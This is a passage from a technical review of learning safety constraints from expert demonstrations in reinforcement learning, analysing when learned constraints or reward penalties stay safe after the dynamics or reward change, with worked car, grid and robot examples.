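No practical classifier produces an infinite score either. The networks in these experiments give bounded scores, so someone has to choose the score above which a state counts as forbidden. Yang and Sibai used a cut-off of 0.6 for two of their systems, 0.4 for a third and 0.3 for a fourth, and they describe the results as highly sensitive to this choice. The edge of the recovered tube therefore depends partly on tuning, and after a change of dynamics there are no demonstrations from the target system to retune it with.

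The remaining assumption is that the constraint is hard and depends only on the state. If the constraint has a positive budget, the expert may occasionally enter the tube, and the scores there become finite. If the classifier also takes actions as input, it marks actions that lead into the tube as well, because the expert never takes them. For example, a ban on accelerating ten metres from a wall depends on the vehicle even more clearly than a ban on being there at high speed.

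The reverse can happen if the classifier takes only part of the state as input, such as the car's position but not its speed. Careful drivers pass slowly through the last metre before a wall when they park, so the demonstrations cover every position in front of the wall and the classifier marks only the wall as unsafe. It cannot represent the part of the tube that depends on speed. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), by Glen Chou and colleagues, describes a method that can produce the same result. The method divides a constraint space, which need not be the full state space, into cells. It then looks for a way to label the cells safe or unsafe that is consistent with the safe demonstrations and with a set of trajectories it has inferred to be unsafe. If the constraint space leaves out speed, the learned constraint cannot account for braking distance. Leaving out speed doesn't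 always remove the whole tube, though. On an icy slope above a cliff, there can be positions from which the car will go over the edge at any speed, and a constraint on positions will include them.

### The test with two cars

Qadri and colleagues test the result on a variant of the Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle that moves along its heading and steers by turning. The state is the position (x, y) and the heading θ. The motion follows

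ẋ = (0.6 + v) cos θ + d₁, ẏ = (0.6 + v) sin θ + d₂, θ̇ = ω,

where a dot means rate of change. The controller chooses v and ω, and d₁ and d₂ are disturbances of up to 0.6 in either direction. The failure set is a disc of radius 1 around the origin. An agile car can set both v and ω anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5, and a less agile car is limited to the range from −0.7 to 0.7.

An agile car facing the disc can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the disturbance can push it even when both components act together (about 0.85). A less agile car facing the disc can reverse at only 0.1 and takes about 4.5 seconds to make a half-turn, so if it is close, the disturbance can push it in before it has turned away. Its tube therefore extends well beyond the disc, while the agile car's tube is nearly the same as the disc.

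For each car, Qadri and colleagues trained an expert that knew where the obstacle was and recorded it driving between many pairs of starts and goals. One version of the paper lists about 150 of these tasks, and another lists about 200 and three random seeds. A multi-task version of the inference loop then learned one constraint for all the tasks, and states scoring above 0.6 counted as unsafe. To find the true tubes, the researchers solved the Hamilton–Jacobi equation numerically on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 cells. The solution gives, for every state, the closest the car must come to the failure set under the best control and the worst disturbance.

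The learned constraints resembled the computed tubes. Although the obstacle was the same for both cars, the less agile car's constraint was larger. Qadri and colleagues attribute the classification errors to limited coverage, since the loop has to train a complete reinforcement-learning policy for every task and more tasks would have required too much training. They suggest that earlier work seemed to recover F because experiments in this field commonly use agile systems, whose tubes are hard to distinguish from their failure sets.

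The test supports the main prediction but doesn't reproduce the theorem's conditions. The experts came from an approximate training method with an entropy bonus, so they were not exact maximisers, and most of the coverage presumably came from the variety of tasks. The comparison also involves only one family of vehicles with a three-dimensional state. Yang and Sibai's inverted pendulum experiment offers some independent support. The constraint they learned marked most of the failure states and also the states that lead to them, though they judged this by eye against labels from a known safety function.

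### Two cars and a wall

A simpler example shows what happens when the two vehicles exchange constraints. Two cars drive straight towards a wall at 10 m/s. They cannot steer or reverse. One brakes at 5 m/s² and the other at 2.5 m/s². A car at speed v with braking a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so the stronger car needs 10 metres and the weaker one needs 20. With x for the distance to the wall, the tubes are

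stronger car: x < v²/10, weaker car: x < v²/5.

The failure set, x < 0, is the same for both cars.

If the stronger car is given the weaker car's tube, it must begin to brake 20 metres from the wall, as if its brakes were half as good as they are. It won't hit anything, because the tube includes the wall, but it will take longer than necessary to get there. From 20 metres away, it could drive at full speed for one second and brake for two, reaching the wall in three seconds. The transferred constraint makes it brake gently the whole way, which takes four.

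The learned constraint can make the task impossible. Suppose the car has to pass a gate 8 metres from the wall at 8 m/s. The stronger car can do this safely because it can stop from that speed in 6.4 metres. The weaker car would need 12.8 metres, so its tube includes the gate at that speed, and no plan that obeys the constraint completes the task. If the stronger car instead starts 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, it could stop with 5 metres to spare, but its starting state already violates the constraint.

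An exact tube contains the failure set F, whatever dynamics produced it. A policy that stays out of the tube therefore stays out of F under P, P′ or any other transition law, provided that F itself has not changed. Transferring the constraint may reduce reward or leave no policy that satisfies it, but any policy that does satisfy it will still avoid F. A learned tube that is missing some states does not give this guarantee.

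Using the stronger car's tube as the constraint for the weaker car looks much more dangerous, because the set is too small. At 15 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, the weaker car is already certain to crash, but the constraint still allows that state. If the car brakes as hard as it can from there, it enters the set only 5 metres from the wall, still moving at 7.1 m/s, and hits the wall at 5 m/s.

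But a car that obeys the constraint for its whole journey never gets into this position. To reach the wall at any speed, it would first have to pass through the marked set, which the constraint forbids. It can stay out of that set for good only by starting to brake at least 20 metres from the wall. A planner that has the constraint and the weaker car's dynamics will therefore find the car's true braking point if it plans far enough ahead. From that point, it must plan about four seconds ahead, the weaker car's full stopping time.

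### Checking the paper's transfer cases

The same argument covers any two systems in which the weaker one's actions are a subset of the stronger one's and everything else is equal. Whatever the weaker system can do, the stronger one can do too. If the stronger system can't escape from some state, neither can the weaker one, so

F ⊆ BRT_strong(F) ⊆ BRT_weak(F).

The transferred tube contains F and lies inside the weaker system's own tube. The earlier proof therefore applies with the weaker system's dynamics in place of P, and the transferred constraint permits exactly the policies that the true constraint permits. The weaker system thus loses no safety or reward. The same holds if the weaker system also faces a stronger disturbance, which can only enlarge its tube. The general condition for a safe transfer doesn't require the two systems to be ordered in this way, but the ordering makes it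 possible to check the paper's claims.

Across its versions, the paper considers three transfers. One applies the constraint from a less agile system to an agile one. Qadri and colleagues expect the constraint to be over-conservative and make paths longer than necessary. This is right, and it matches the example of the stronger car that has to brake 20 metres from the wall. The paper doesn't mention that the agile system may also be left with no permitted policy.

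A second transfer goes from the agile car to the less agile one. Qadri and colleagues point out that the constraint underestimates the less agile car's tube, and they conclude that the robot will likely enter unsafe regions and then the failure set. Their warning is about the period when the policy is still exploring, and it is sound for that period. A car that learns by trial and error discovers that it can't avoid failure from a state only by crashing from it, whereas a constraint that marked the whole tube would have ruled that state out sooner. But the warning doesn't apply to the final policy if training succeeds. The less agile car's limits, ±0.7, lie inside the agile car's limits, ±1.5, and the nominal speed and the disturbance are the same, so if the sets are exact, the less agile car's final policy would be as safe and as well rewarded as if the engineer had given it F.

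When the constraint is transferred from a moderately agile system to a less agile one, it rules out no state that the less agile system could have used, provided that system's actions are a subset of the other's. Every state the constraint marks beyond F is one from which the moderately agile system can't avoid failure, so the less agile system can't either. The paper is therefore wrong to call this transfer over-conservative for a planner, though the constraint may look too cautious because the moderately agile system's tube is visibly larger than F.

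A target system might reasonably be called less agile than the source even if the two don't nest. Suppose the source car has decent brakes but can't steer, and the target car has poor brakes but steers well. The target can swerve round the wall from states in which the source would have hit it. The transferred tube forbids those states, so the target loses reward. This loss depends on whether the target can escape from any of the states that the source couldn't, not on which car is more agile.

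### When the agent checks only the next step

Many robots use a safety filter instead of planning a whole route around their safety constraint. The filter checks the actions of a controller built for the task and overrides any that look dangerous. Wang and colleagues describe three parts of such a filter: a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system in the safe set, and a rule for switching between the task controller and the fallback. The filter keeps the system safe indefinitely if the system starts in a set that the fallback policy can keep it in, the fallback's actions always pass the monitor, and the filter rejects every action that fails.

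In the source environment, a monitor that uses the tube only has to check the next state, because from any state outside the tube, at least one action leads to another state outside it. A planner can use F or the tube with the same result, but a filter that looks one step ahead cannot. If the filter's monitor checked only for the wall, it would let the car drive at 10 m/s until the wall was less than a step away.

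The weaker car is an example of how a transferred tube can fail. Its filter uses the stronger car's constraint and checks the state a tenth of a second ahead. At 15 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, the next state is 14 metres away, well outside the 10-metre marked zone, so the filter does not intervene, even though the car can no longer avoid a crash. Braking fully at 15 metres would reduce the impact to 5 m/s, but the filter does not order this because its check still passes. If the task controller keeps its speed until the check first fails, about 10 metres from the wall, the car hits at about 7 m/s even with full braking from there. By then the filter has no safe action to switch to, because every available action leads into the marked set.

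In the opposite direction, the filter works. The stronger car can always copy what the weaker one would do, so from any state outside the weaker car's tube it has an action that keeps it outside. The two kinds of agent thus have opposite problems with the same exchange:

| Exact tube moved from | Planner that looks ahead to a full stop | Filter that checks only the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger car to weaker car | Safe, with no loss of reward | Can crash |
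| Weaker car to stronger car | Safe, but may lose reward or find no permitted plan | Safe if it starts outside the tube, but may lose reward |

The paper's warning about the less agile car is therefore correct for this kind of filter, as it is for exploration.

One remedy is to have the filter check further ahead. *Priority-based intersection management with kinodynamic constraints* (2013), which coordinates robots at a crossing, lets a robot accelerate for one time step only if all the robots could then brake as hard as possible without colliding or violating their priorities. Otherwise, the robot must brake. If the calculation used the weaker car's own braking ability, such a check would stop that car from continuing at full speed once it was 20 metres from the wall. The check would need only the wall's location, and the stronger car's tube would work equally well in its place.

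Even when the dynamics don't change, a next-state check is sensitive to small errors. Yang and Sibai compared two ways of using a learned constraint to keep a simulated quadrotor from hitting the ground. The first tried controls from a grid, simulated each for one interval of 0.05 seconds, and chose the one closest to the task controller's choice that did not end in a state the constraint marked unsafe. It crashed in 32 per cent of runs, or 24 per cent with a finer grid. The second used the same constraint to train a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe region, and crashed in 17 per cent of runs. Because the source and target dynamics were identical, the next-state check would have been sufficient with an exact tube and a fine enough grid. The collisions came from errors in the learned boundary and from the coarseness of the grid. If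 the target robot had weaker brakes, the boundary would also have been in the wrong place.

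## When a transferred constraint keeps the new policy safe

The car with weak brakes stayed safe under the stronger car's constraint because it could not reach the wall without first entering a marked state. Similar reasoning works for any hard constraint. Its budget of zero rules out certain state-action pairs, so safety under a new transition law depends only on which pairs the agent can still reach. With a positive budget, the agent may incur some cost, so safety also depends on how much cost the learner assigned to each pair.

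### What a hard constraint has to cover

Let the true cost c* and the inferred cost ĉ be non-negative, and let the budget be zero. (If the true constraint differs between the two environments, c* means the target's.) A policy then obeys ĉ exactly when it has no chance of ever using a pair with ĉ(s, a) > 0, and the same goes for c*. Now suppose that

ĉ(s, a) > 0 wherever c*(s, a) > 0.

If the learned constraint ĉ marks every state-action pair that is truly forbidden, a policy that obeys ĉ never uses a forbidden pair. This condition doesn't depend on the new dynamics P′ or the reward, so an engineer who has established it can change both. ĉ doesn't have to mark pairs that no policy can reach under P′.

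This argument depends on the sign of ĉ but not on its magnitude. If ĉ could be negative, an agent could enter a forbidden state and offset the cost by collecting negative cost elsewhere. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a constraint function that may be negative, but rules out such offsetting by requiring the constraint to hold with probability one at every step. The inclusion condition then works as before.

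An exact backward reachable tube meets the condition because it contains the failure set. A constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do also meets the condition. Yue and colleagues call this the trivial solution and reject it because it gives up reward.

Inclusion is more than safety requires. When the learner marks only the two ends of the lion's bridge, the middle squares fail the condition, yet an agent that moves one square at a time is safe. What matters is whether a policy that obeys ĉ can use a truly forbidden pair under P′. In a finite environment, an engineer can work out which pairs such policies can use:

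- Delete every pair with ĉ(s, a) > 0.
- Delete every pair that might lead to a state with no pairs left, and repeat until nothing more goes.
- Keep the remaining pairs that the agent can reach from the starting states.

If a possible starting state has lost all its pairs, no policy satisfies ĉ. Otherwise, every policy that satisfies ĉ is safe under P′ if and only if c* is zero on all the remaining pairs. A single exception breaks this guarantee. Suppose that pair has a reward of 1 and every other pair has a reward of 0. Some policy that satisfies ĉ earns a positive reward, so the best such policy does too, and it can do so only by using the forbidden pair. Real tasks seldom have a reward like this, so an agent with an incomplete constraint may go a long time without an accident, but its safety then depends on the reward.

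The engineer doesn't know c* in full and so can't run this test mechanically, but can still list the pairs worth inspecting, which are those that ĉ leaves usable under P′ but not under P. No agent that obeyed ĉ could have used these pairs in the source, so nothing that happened there could have shown that ĉ should forbid them.

The procedure uses P′ only to determine which next states are possible, not how likely they are. If P and P′ allow the same transitions, a hard constraint permits the same policies in both environments, so a constraint that kept every permitted policy safe in the source also does so in the target. Yue and colleagues test transfer in grid worlds that meet this condition. The environment replaces the agent's action with a random one 5 per cent of the time in the source and 10 per cent in the target, which adds no new transitions.

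When the possible transitions do change, a new transition can let the agent bypass the marked states, as jumping does on the bridge. Removing a transition can be just as dangerous. Suppose a ledge leads to a second lion, and wind sometimes blows walkers off the ledge into a ravine. The learner marks the ravine but not the second lion. This is enough in the source, because every policy that obeys ĉ must stay off the ledge to avoid the ravine. In a target without wind, ĉ permits the ledge, and the agent can walk along it to the lion.

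Demonstrations cannot establish the inclusion condition, because they contain no evidence of prohibitions that never reduced the expert's reward. An inaccurate model of the source dynamics can cause the learned constraint to miss further prohibitions. Zhang and colleagues fit a dynamics model to safe demonstrations, use it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward, and treat these as behaviour the expert was avoiding. Where the model is wrong, it may misplace these trajectories, and therefore the regions marked as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues analyse how sensitive the recovered constraint is to such errors when its mathematical form is known in advance.

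### Pairs that are critical in both environments

Yue and colleagues start from a much weaker assumption than inclusion, which is that the source and target have at least one critical pair in common. Let A be the source expert's reward advantage and A′ the advantage of the expert in the target, computed with the target's reward and dynamics. The shared critical pairs are

G = { (s, a) : A(s, a) > 0 and A′(s, a) > 0 },

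and the assumption is that G is not empty. Their lemma states that, under a hard constraint, any feasible ĉ prevents the agent from using any pair in G in the target.

The proof has two steps. A pair in G is critical in the source, so ĉ(s, a) must be positive once the estimate is accurate enough. A positive cost under a budget of zero then excludes the pair, whatever the dynamics. The second step is sound, and is just the inclusion argument for a single pair. But the first step does not follow from the definition of a feasible cost. For a critical pair, the definition requires only that Q^ĉ(s, a) > V^ĉ(s), where

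Q^ĉ(s, a) = ĉ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^ĉ(s′).

The second term alone can make the right-hand side positive. ĉ(s, a) may then be zero, because the cost is assigned to the state the action leads to. The second term contains P, so the protection can disappear when P changes.

A transferred constraint keeps the new policy safe in the following constructed example. A delivery robot stands at the top of a bank. It can drive straight down for a reward of 2 or take a path for a reward of 1, and the episode ends one step after it arrives. At the foot of the bank is a ditch, with a road beyond it, and the true constraint forbids being in the ditch or on the road. Driving straight down lands the source robot in the ditch, while the target robot is faster, so it clears the ditch and lands on the road. An expert takes the path in both environments. Driving down has an advantage of 1 in both, so it belongs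 to G.

One feasible cost function assigns 1 to being in the ditch and 0 to everything else. Under this function, driving down has cost γ in the source and the path has cost 0, which explains the expert's choice. The source robot can't reach the road, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about it. In the target, the same function assigns no cost to driving down or to the road. The agent drives down, earns 2 and ends up on the road, using a pair that the lemma was supposed to exclude.

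The lemma is correct if the cost falls on the pair itself, as it does under the convention V = 0 that Yue and colleagues adopted for hard constraints in 2024. The explicit formula then reduces to ĉ = Aζ, which is positive at every critical pair, so the proof holds. In the example, the learner would have to put the cost on driving down, which would also stop the target robot. With the cost on the pair, the lemma holds for any P′ and doesn't need the condition on A′, because the constraint excludes every pair that was critical in the source, whether or not that pair is still tempting or dangerous.

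This reading doesn't fit the 2025 paper's illustration. There, the learner marks a forbidden cell, and Yue and colleagues argue that the mark invalidates any visit to that cell. The mark does rule out the cell under any dynamics, but it doesn't protect the agent from wherever else the tempting action may lead. A mark on the action has the opposite weakness, because a different action may lead to the cell, as in the example with the swapped destinations. An engineer needs to know which kind of mark the algorithm has produced before relying on the lemma.

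Even where the lemma holds, it covers only the pairs in G. If a target has fifty critical pairs and only one was also critical in the source, the target satisfies the assumption, but the lemma does not cover the other forty-nine.

If ĉ marks every pair that is critical in the target, no policy that obeys ĉ can earn more than the target expert, because a policy can do so only by using a critical pair. But this doesn't make the agent safe unless the expert's own policy also obeys ĉ. Suppose a safe road is worth 3, a forbidden shortcut is worth 5 and a forbidden track through a marsh is worth 2. The expert takes the road, so only the shortcut is critical. If ĉ marks the shortcut and unnecessarily marks the road too, the agent will take the forbidden marsh track, because it is the best route ĉ still permits.

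Permitting the road solves this case but not all others. If the marsh track were also worth 3, it still wouldn't be critical, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the road. The inclusion condition avoids both problems because it requires the marsh to be marked, however little reward it offers.

### When the budget is positive

Few learned constraints are strictly hard, with a budget of zero. The method of Anwar and colleagues needs a small positive budget, and random disturbances also make one necessary. In a grid where one random move can follow another, every policy may have some chance of entering a forbidden cell, in which case no policy meets a budget of zero.

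With a positive budget, marking the right pairs is no longer enough. There is still a simple sufficient condition, which is that

ĉ(s, a) ≥ c*(s, a) for every pair the agent can reach in the target.

Every policy's inferred cost is then at least as large as its true cost under any P′, so a policy whose inferred cost is within the budget also has a true cost within the budget. This condition is much harder to establish than inclusion, since demonstrations often don't determine how large a cost is.

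Without it, the engineer has to work out what the new dynamics do to the cost. Take a fixed policy π, and let V^c be its cost value function under P. Its expected cost changes by

C′(π) − C(π) = (γ/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ′(s, a) Σ [P′(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] V^c(s′),

where ρ′ is the policy's occupancy measure under P′, the outer sum runs over pairs and the inner one runs over next states. The inner sum measures how far a single step under the new dynamics shifts the agent towards states with a higher future cost. The outer sum adds up these shifts over the pairs that the policy uses in the target. A change in dynamics therefore matters only where the agent goes, and only if the states it now reaches have a different future cost from those it used to reach.

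Yue and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for Q^c and let the policy change too. If the policy is π in the source and π′ in the target, then

Q′ − Q = (I − γP′π′)⁻¹ [γ(P′ − P)π′ + γP(π′ − π)] Q,

where I is the identity matrix and the inverse adds up the discounted future. One term in the brackets comes from the change in dynamics and the other from the change in policy. The reward does not appear. They count this as an advantage over a learned reward penalty, whose formula has a third term for the change in reward. A new reward can still do harm, however, because it changes π′.

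Their one positive result about the safety of soft constraints assumes that the dynamics don't change. They conclude that a feasible ĉ still keeps the agent away from the pairs in G if P′ = P and every policy that is optimal in the source is also optimal in the target. Even then, the conclusion is too strong, because the proof considers only one departure from the expert's policy at a time.

For a counterexample, suppose the agent starts in X or Y with equal probability, acts once and stops, and its average cost must not exceed a budget of 1. The expert earns 1 at a cost of 1 in either state. In X, the agent could instead earn nothing at no cost. In Y, it could instead take a risky action that earns 1.5 in the source and 5 in the target. This action has a true cost of 10, but the learner estimates its cost ĉ as 2. All other estimates are correct. The expert's policy is optimal in the source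 under either cost function, and in the target under the true cost. But in the target, an agent that maximizes reward within the budget under ĉ takes the zero-cost action in X so that it can take the risky action in Y. It earns 2.5 on average at an average inferred cost of exactly 1, but its average true cost is 5.

### A route that becomes affordable

In that counterexample the reward changed. In the two-column grid of Yue and colleagues, only the dynamics change. The learner has put the cost of the cell on the direct route at 0.85 instead of 1, and in the target the step into that cell misses one time in ten. The discount factor is 0.7 and the agent enters the cell after two steps, so the cost counts for 0.7² = 0.49 of its face value. The budget is 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.392. (The paper prints 0.7⁻² in place of 0.7², which would make later costs count for more than earlier ones. The slip multiplies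 the budget and the costs by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison.)

| Cost of the direct route | Source | Target | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 0.4165 | 0.375 | 0.392 |
| True | 0.490 | 0.441 | 0.392 |

In the target, the direct route's inferred cost is within the budget, but its true cost is not. The same failure occurs whenever the chance of missing the cell is between about 6 and 20 per cent. Below that range, the inferred cost also exceeds the budget, so the agent avoids the route. Above it, the true cost is within the budget too. At the 10 per cent miss rate here, a slightly better estimate of the cell's cost, 0.9, would have kept the route forbidden.

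An agent that could randomise could take the direct route 94 per cent of the time in the source and stay within its inferred budget, but its true cost would be 0.461, which is over the true budget even before the dynamics changed. So the error is in the estimate, and the restriction to deterministic policies hid it until the dynamics changed.

### How much of the budget to hold back

An engineer can guard against new dynamics by keeping the policy's cost, C(π), below the budget by some margin. The formula for C′(π) − C(π) shows how large a margin is enough. Suppose costs lie between 0 and C, and the L1 change in the next-state probabilities (the sum of their absolute changes) is at most δ for every state-action pair.

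V^c lies between 0 and C/(1 − γ). Both sets of next-state probabilities add up to one, so subtracting a constant from V^c leaves the inner sum unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint, C/(2(1 − γ)), leaves values that are no further than C/(2(1 − γ)) from zero, so the inner sum is at most δC/(2(1 − γ)) in size. The occupancy measure ρ′ also adds up to one, which gives

|C′(π) − C(π)| ≤ γδC / (2(1 − γ)²).

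A policy whose true cost in the source is below the budget by at least this margin will stay within budget in the target.

This is the simulation lemma, a standard result about rewards, with costs in their place. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a proof that uses the same midpoint and then derive a tighter bound. They point out that the usual argument lets the two environments drift apart by a further δ at every step, until it has misplaced more probability than there is. By tracking how much the two distributions over states still overlap, they get

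|C′(π) − C(π)| ≤ C/(1 − γ) − C/(1 − γ(1 − δ/2)).

In the grid, missing the cell one time in ten moves 0.1 of the probability from one state to another, so δ is 0.2. With C = 1 and γ = 0.7, the standard margin is 0.7 × 0.2 / (2 × 0.09), or about 0.78. The budget is 0.392, so the bound could not certify even a policy with zero constraint cost in the source. A miss rate of 5 per cent would require a margin of 0.389, almost the entire budget. The tighter bound gives a margin of 0.63 for the 10 per cent rate, which still exceeds the budget.

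The standard margin is even looser over longer horizons. At γ = 0.99 and the same δ, it is 990, although no policy can have a total cost above 100. The tighter bound is about 91.

Lobel and Parr show that the tighter bound can't be improved without further information, by constructing two environments that differ by exactly that amount. Stated in terms of costs, their example has one state with a cost of 1 per step and another with no cost. In the first environment, the agent moves from the costly state to the free one with probability δ/2 at each step and then stays there. In the second, it never leaves the costly state. A policy can therefore meet a cost limit in the first environment and far exceed it in the second.

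Most changes in dynamics are very different from this one, and an engineer who knows where the change is can use a much smaller margin. In the grid, only one pair changes, the agent uses it once, and it can incur the cell's cost only once. With these facts, the exact formula gives a reduction of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.049 in the true cost, about a sixteenth of the standard margin. If the step had become more reliable by the same amount, the cost would have risen by 0.049, and holding back that much of the budget would have covered the increase.

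A margin for the change in dynamics doesn't correct errors in ĉ. The bound compares one cost function under two transition laws, but the engineer sees only inferred costs. Suppose ĉ never understates a policy's true cost under the source dynamics. A single margin is then enough if the engineer evaluates the policy under those dynamics. An engineer who evaluates it under P′ needs twice the margin, because the change in dynamics may have lowered the inferred cost while raising the true cost.

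In the grid, ĉ understates the cost of the direct route by 15 per cent in both environments, so the engineer would also need an allowance for that error. The engineer cannot determine the size of this allowance from the demonstrations. Training against a range of transition laws can build in some reserve, but its size depends on the range the engineer chose.

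## Why a learned penalty transfers differently from a learned constraint

By the end of training, most of the algorithms described so far have the agent maximizing an ordinary reward minus a penalty, r − λc. A single learned penalty would often produce the same behaviour in the source environment with less work, so why learn the cost c and the multiplier λ separately?

### Learning the penalty in one piece

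Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe constraint inference as a game with three players. If J(π, f) is the expected total of f under a policy π, the game is

max_c max_λ min_π [ J(π^E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) ].

One player chooses the cost and another chooses the multiplier, both to widen the gap between expert and learner. A third player chooses the learner's policy to close that gap.

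In this game, c and λ appear only as the product λc. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to remove a player. Suppose the learner picks its cost from a class that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members, which they call a convex cone. Any product λc is then already a cost in the class, so a game without the multiplier can reach every penalty that the full game can. The full game can also reach every penalty in the smaller one, by setting λ to 1. The two games therefore have the same value, and what remains is

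max_c min_π [ J(π^E, r − c) − J(π, r − c) ].

Learning a penalty is inverse reinforcement learning, the older problem of finding a reward under which the expert is optimal, except that the learner starts from the known reward r.

The network of Anwar and colleagues doesn't meet the condition, because its cost always lies between 0 and 1. Hugessen and colleagues replace it with a network whose output has no upper bound. Their basic version, IRL-Base, clips the output to between 0 and 20. This strictly breaks the condition again, but they expect rescaled rewards to keep the necessary penalty within that range. A fuller version, IRL-Plus, drops the clipping and discourages large costs on the expert's own trajectories. It also estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks, and periodically resets the last layer of the cost network so it can adapt to a changing penalty.

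Hugessen and colleagues tested both versions on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay on one side of a line, and compared them with a benchmark implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method. IRL-Plus collected more reward before the first violation on all four summary statistics and had a lower violation rate on three of the four. However, their method used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from the benchmark's, their attempt to run the constrained method with that same algorithm performed poorly, and results varied a lot between runs. They therefore conclude only that the simpler method is competitive. They trained and tested every policy in the same environment, so the results don't show how well either method transfers.

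### A price set in the source environment

Yue and colleagues call the learned term a reward correction and write it Δr. A correction is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal for the reward r + Δr without a constraint. They accept that corrections are easier to learn than constraints, but argue that corrections are less safe to transfer.

Their example is the two-column grid from the previous section, this time with a hard constraint. The agent starts at the bottom of the left column, and the goal at the top of that column is worth 10. The middle cell of the left column is forbidden. The discount factor is 0.7. Just below the forbidden cell, the agent chooses between going straight up and going around through the right column, which takes two more steps.

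From that point, the straight route is worth 0.7² × 10 = 4.9 and the detour is worth 0.7⁴ × 10 = 2.401, so the expert gives up 2.499 by taking the detour. Any penalty on the forbidden cell larger than 2.499 explains this choice. Yue and colleagues use a penalty of 3, which reduces the straight route's value to 1.9 and leaves the detour ahead by 0.501.

The penalty subtracts 3 units of reward when the agent enters the cell, so the agent will enter whenever doing so gains more than 3. In the source environment, it never does. The size of the penalty depends on what the expert could have gained by entering, plus any margin the learner added, and not on how dangerous the cell is.

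In the target environment of Yue and colleagues, the goal is worth 20 and four cells have a noise level of 0.3. The straight route is now worth 6.8 after the penalty and the detour is worth 4.046, so the agent goes through the forbidden cell. Because the reward and the dynamics change together, the example doesn't show which change causes the agent to take that route. The table separates the two effects, and its last row assumes that the noise reduces the detour's value by the same proportion at either reward.

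| Goal reward | Noise | Straight route, after a penalty of 3 | Detour | Penalty needed | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 1.9 | 2.401 | above 2.499 | Detour |
| 20 | No | 6.8 | 4.802 | above 4.998 | Through the cell |
| 20 | Yes | 6.8 | 4.046 | above 5.754 | Through the cell |
| 10 | Yes | 1.9 | about 2.02 | above about 2.88 | Detour |

Doubling the goal reward is enough to make the agent enter the cell, as is any goal reward above about 12. With the reward unchanged, the agent would enter only if the noise cut the detour's value by more than about 21 per cent, from 2.401 to below 1.9, but the noise in the example cuts it by only about 16 per cent. So the failure that Yue and colleagues demonstrate comes from the new reward, and the new dynamics make it only a little worse.

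A different change in the dynamics could cause the same failure even if the reward stays the same. The detour has four steps before it rejoins the straight route. If each of them fails 17 per cent of the time and leaves the agent where it was, the detour is worth only about 1.89, and the agent prefers the forbidden cell. The cell and its penalty haven't changed, but the detour is now slower, so the penalty no longer deters the agent.

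When an engineer transfers an explicit constraint, the solver finds the penalty multiplier using the target's own reward and dynamics, so the engineer doesn't need to know it in advance or carry it over from the source. In the procedure of Kim and colleagues, the multiplier starts at zero in each new constrained problem and rises while the policy is over budget. If the cell has a cost of 1, the multiplier has to exceed 2.499 in the source and 4.998 once the reward doubles.

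Noise complicates the constrained version because it can leave no policy that meets a budget of zero. Yue and colleagues list the cell just below the forbidden one as noisy, but their calculation treats the step from it as certain. An engineer who accounted for that noise would need a small positive budget.

### How the advantage of the safe action disappears

Yue and colleagues generalise the example in a theorem about when a correction fails. In the source, the correction gives the expert's action a higher long-run value than a forbidden action. Both corrected values change in the target. If the forbidden action's value rises relative to the expert's by more than the original gap, and also exceeds the value of every other available action, then by the theorem the correction leads to unsafe behaviour.

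The change in value follows the formula given earlier for costs, with an added term for the change in reward. Let Q and Q′ be the corrected action values in the source and the target, each computed for that environment's expert, and let π and π′ be the two experts' policies. Then

Q′ − Q = (I − γP′π′)⁻¹ [ (r′ − r) + γ(P′ − P)π′Q + γP(π′ − π)Q ].

The bracketed terms are a reward shift, a transition shift and a policy shift. None of these shifts can lead an agent into the forbidden cell if a hard constraint marks it.

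In the grid, the lead is 0.501. If the expert still takes the detour in the target, the policy shift is zero. The reward shift then favours the straight route by about 2.88 and the transition shift by about 0.38, for a total of 3.255. The paper gives 3.701, which doesn't match its own four action values, but either total is far larger than the lead.

The theorem's stated assumptions are not quite enough for its conclusion. It compares actions assuming that the agent afterwards behaves like the target's expert, but an agent that follows the corrected reward may behave differently. For example, a correction that adds a bonus elsewhere might draw the agent onto another safe route. The conclusion does hold if the correction only penalises forbidden pairs and the target's expert passes through the state in question. All safe policies then keep their true reward, so the expert is still the best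 of them. Since the theorem gives an unsafe policy that earns more than the expert, the best policy under the corrected reward must be unsafe.

### What the correction saves in training

Yue and colleagues also compare how much data each approach needs. They assume a simulator that the learner can query at any state-action pair, and that returns a sampled next state and an action of the expert's. With S states, A actions, rewards of at most Rmax and a target accuracy of ε, the sufficient number of samples, leaving out logarithmic factors, is

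corrections: 4γ²Rmax² SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²),

costs: γ²σ² SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²).

Ignoring constants, the bound for costs is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². This factor is about 11 when the discount factor γ is 0.7, the value used in the grids, and 10,000 when γ is 0.99.

The extra factor comes from the reward advantage. To learn a cost, the learner has to work out which pairs are critical, and a small error in the estimated transition law affects the advantage over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The factor is squared because the required number of samples grows with the square of this accumulated error. A correction only has to make the expert's action at least as good as the others, so the learner doesn't need to identify the critical pairs.

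Both formulas are upper bounds on the data needed, so a sharper analysis might narrow the gap between them. The constant σ, like the earlier bound on errors in the cost, grows when the expert gave up very little reward to avoid something. The two accuracies also refer to different things, since an error of 0.1 in a correction is an error in reward, whereas an error of 0.1 in a cost has to be judged against a budget. Yue and colleagues claim on their conference poster that "IRC learns constraint knowledge faster" (IRC is inverse reward correction). This practical claim rests at least as much on their experiments, where corrections converged sooner in the source environments, as on the bounds.

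### What changed in the experiments

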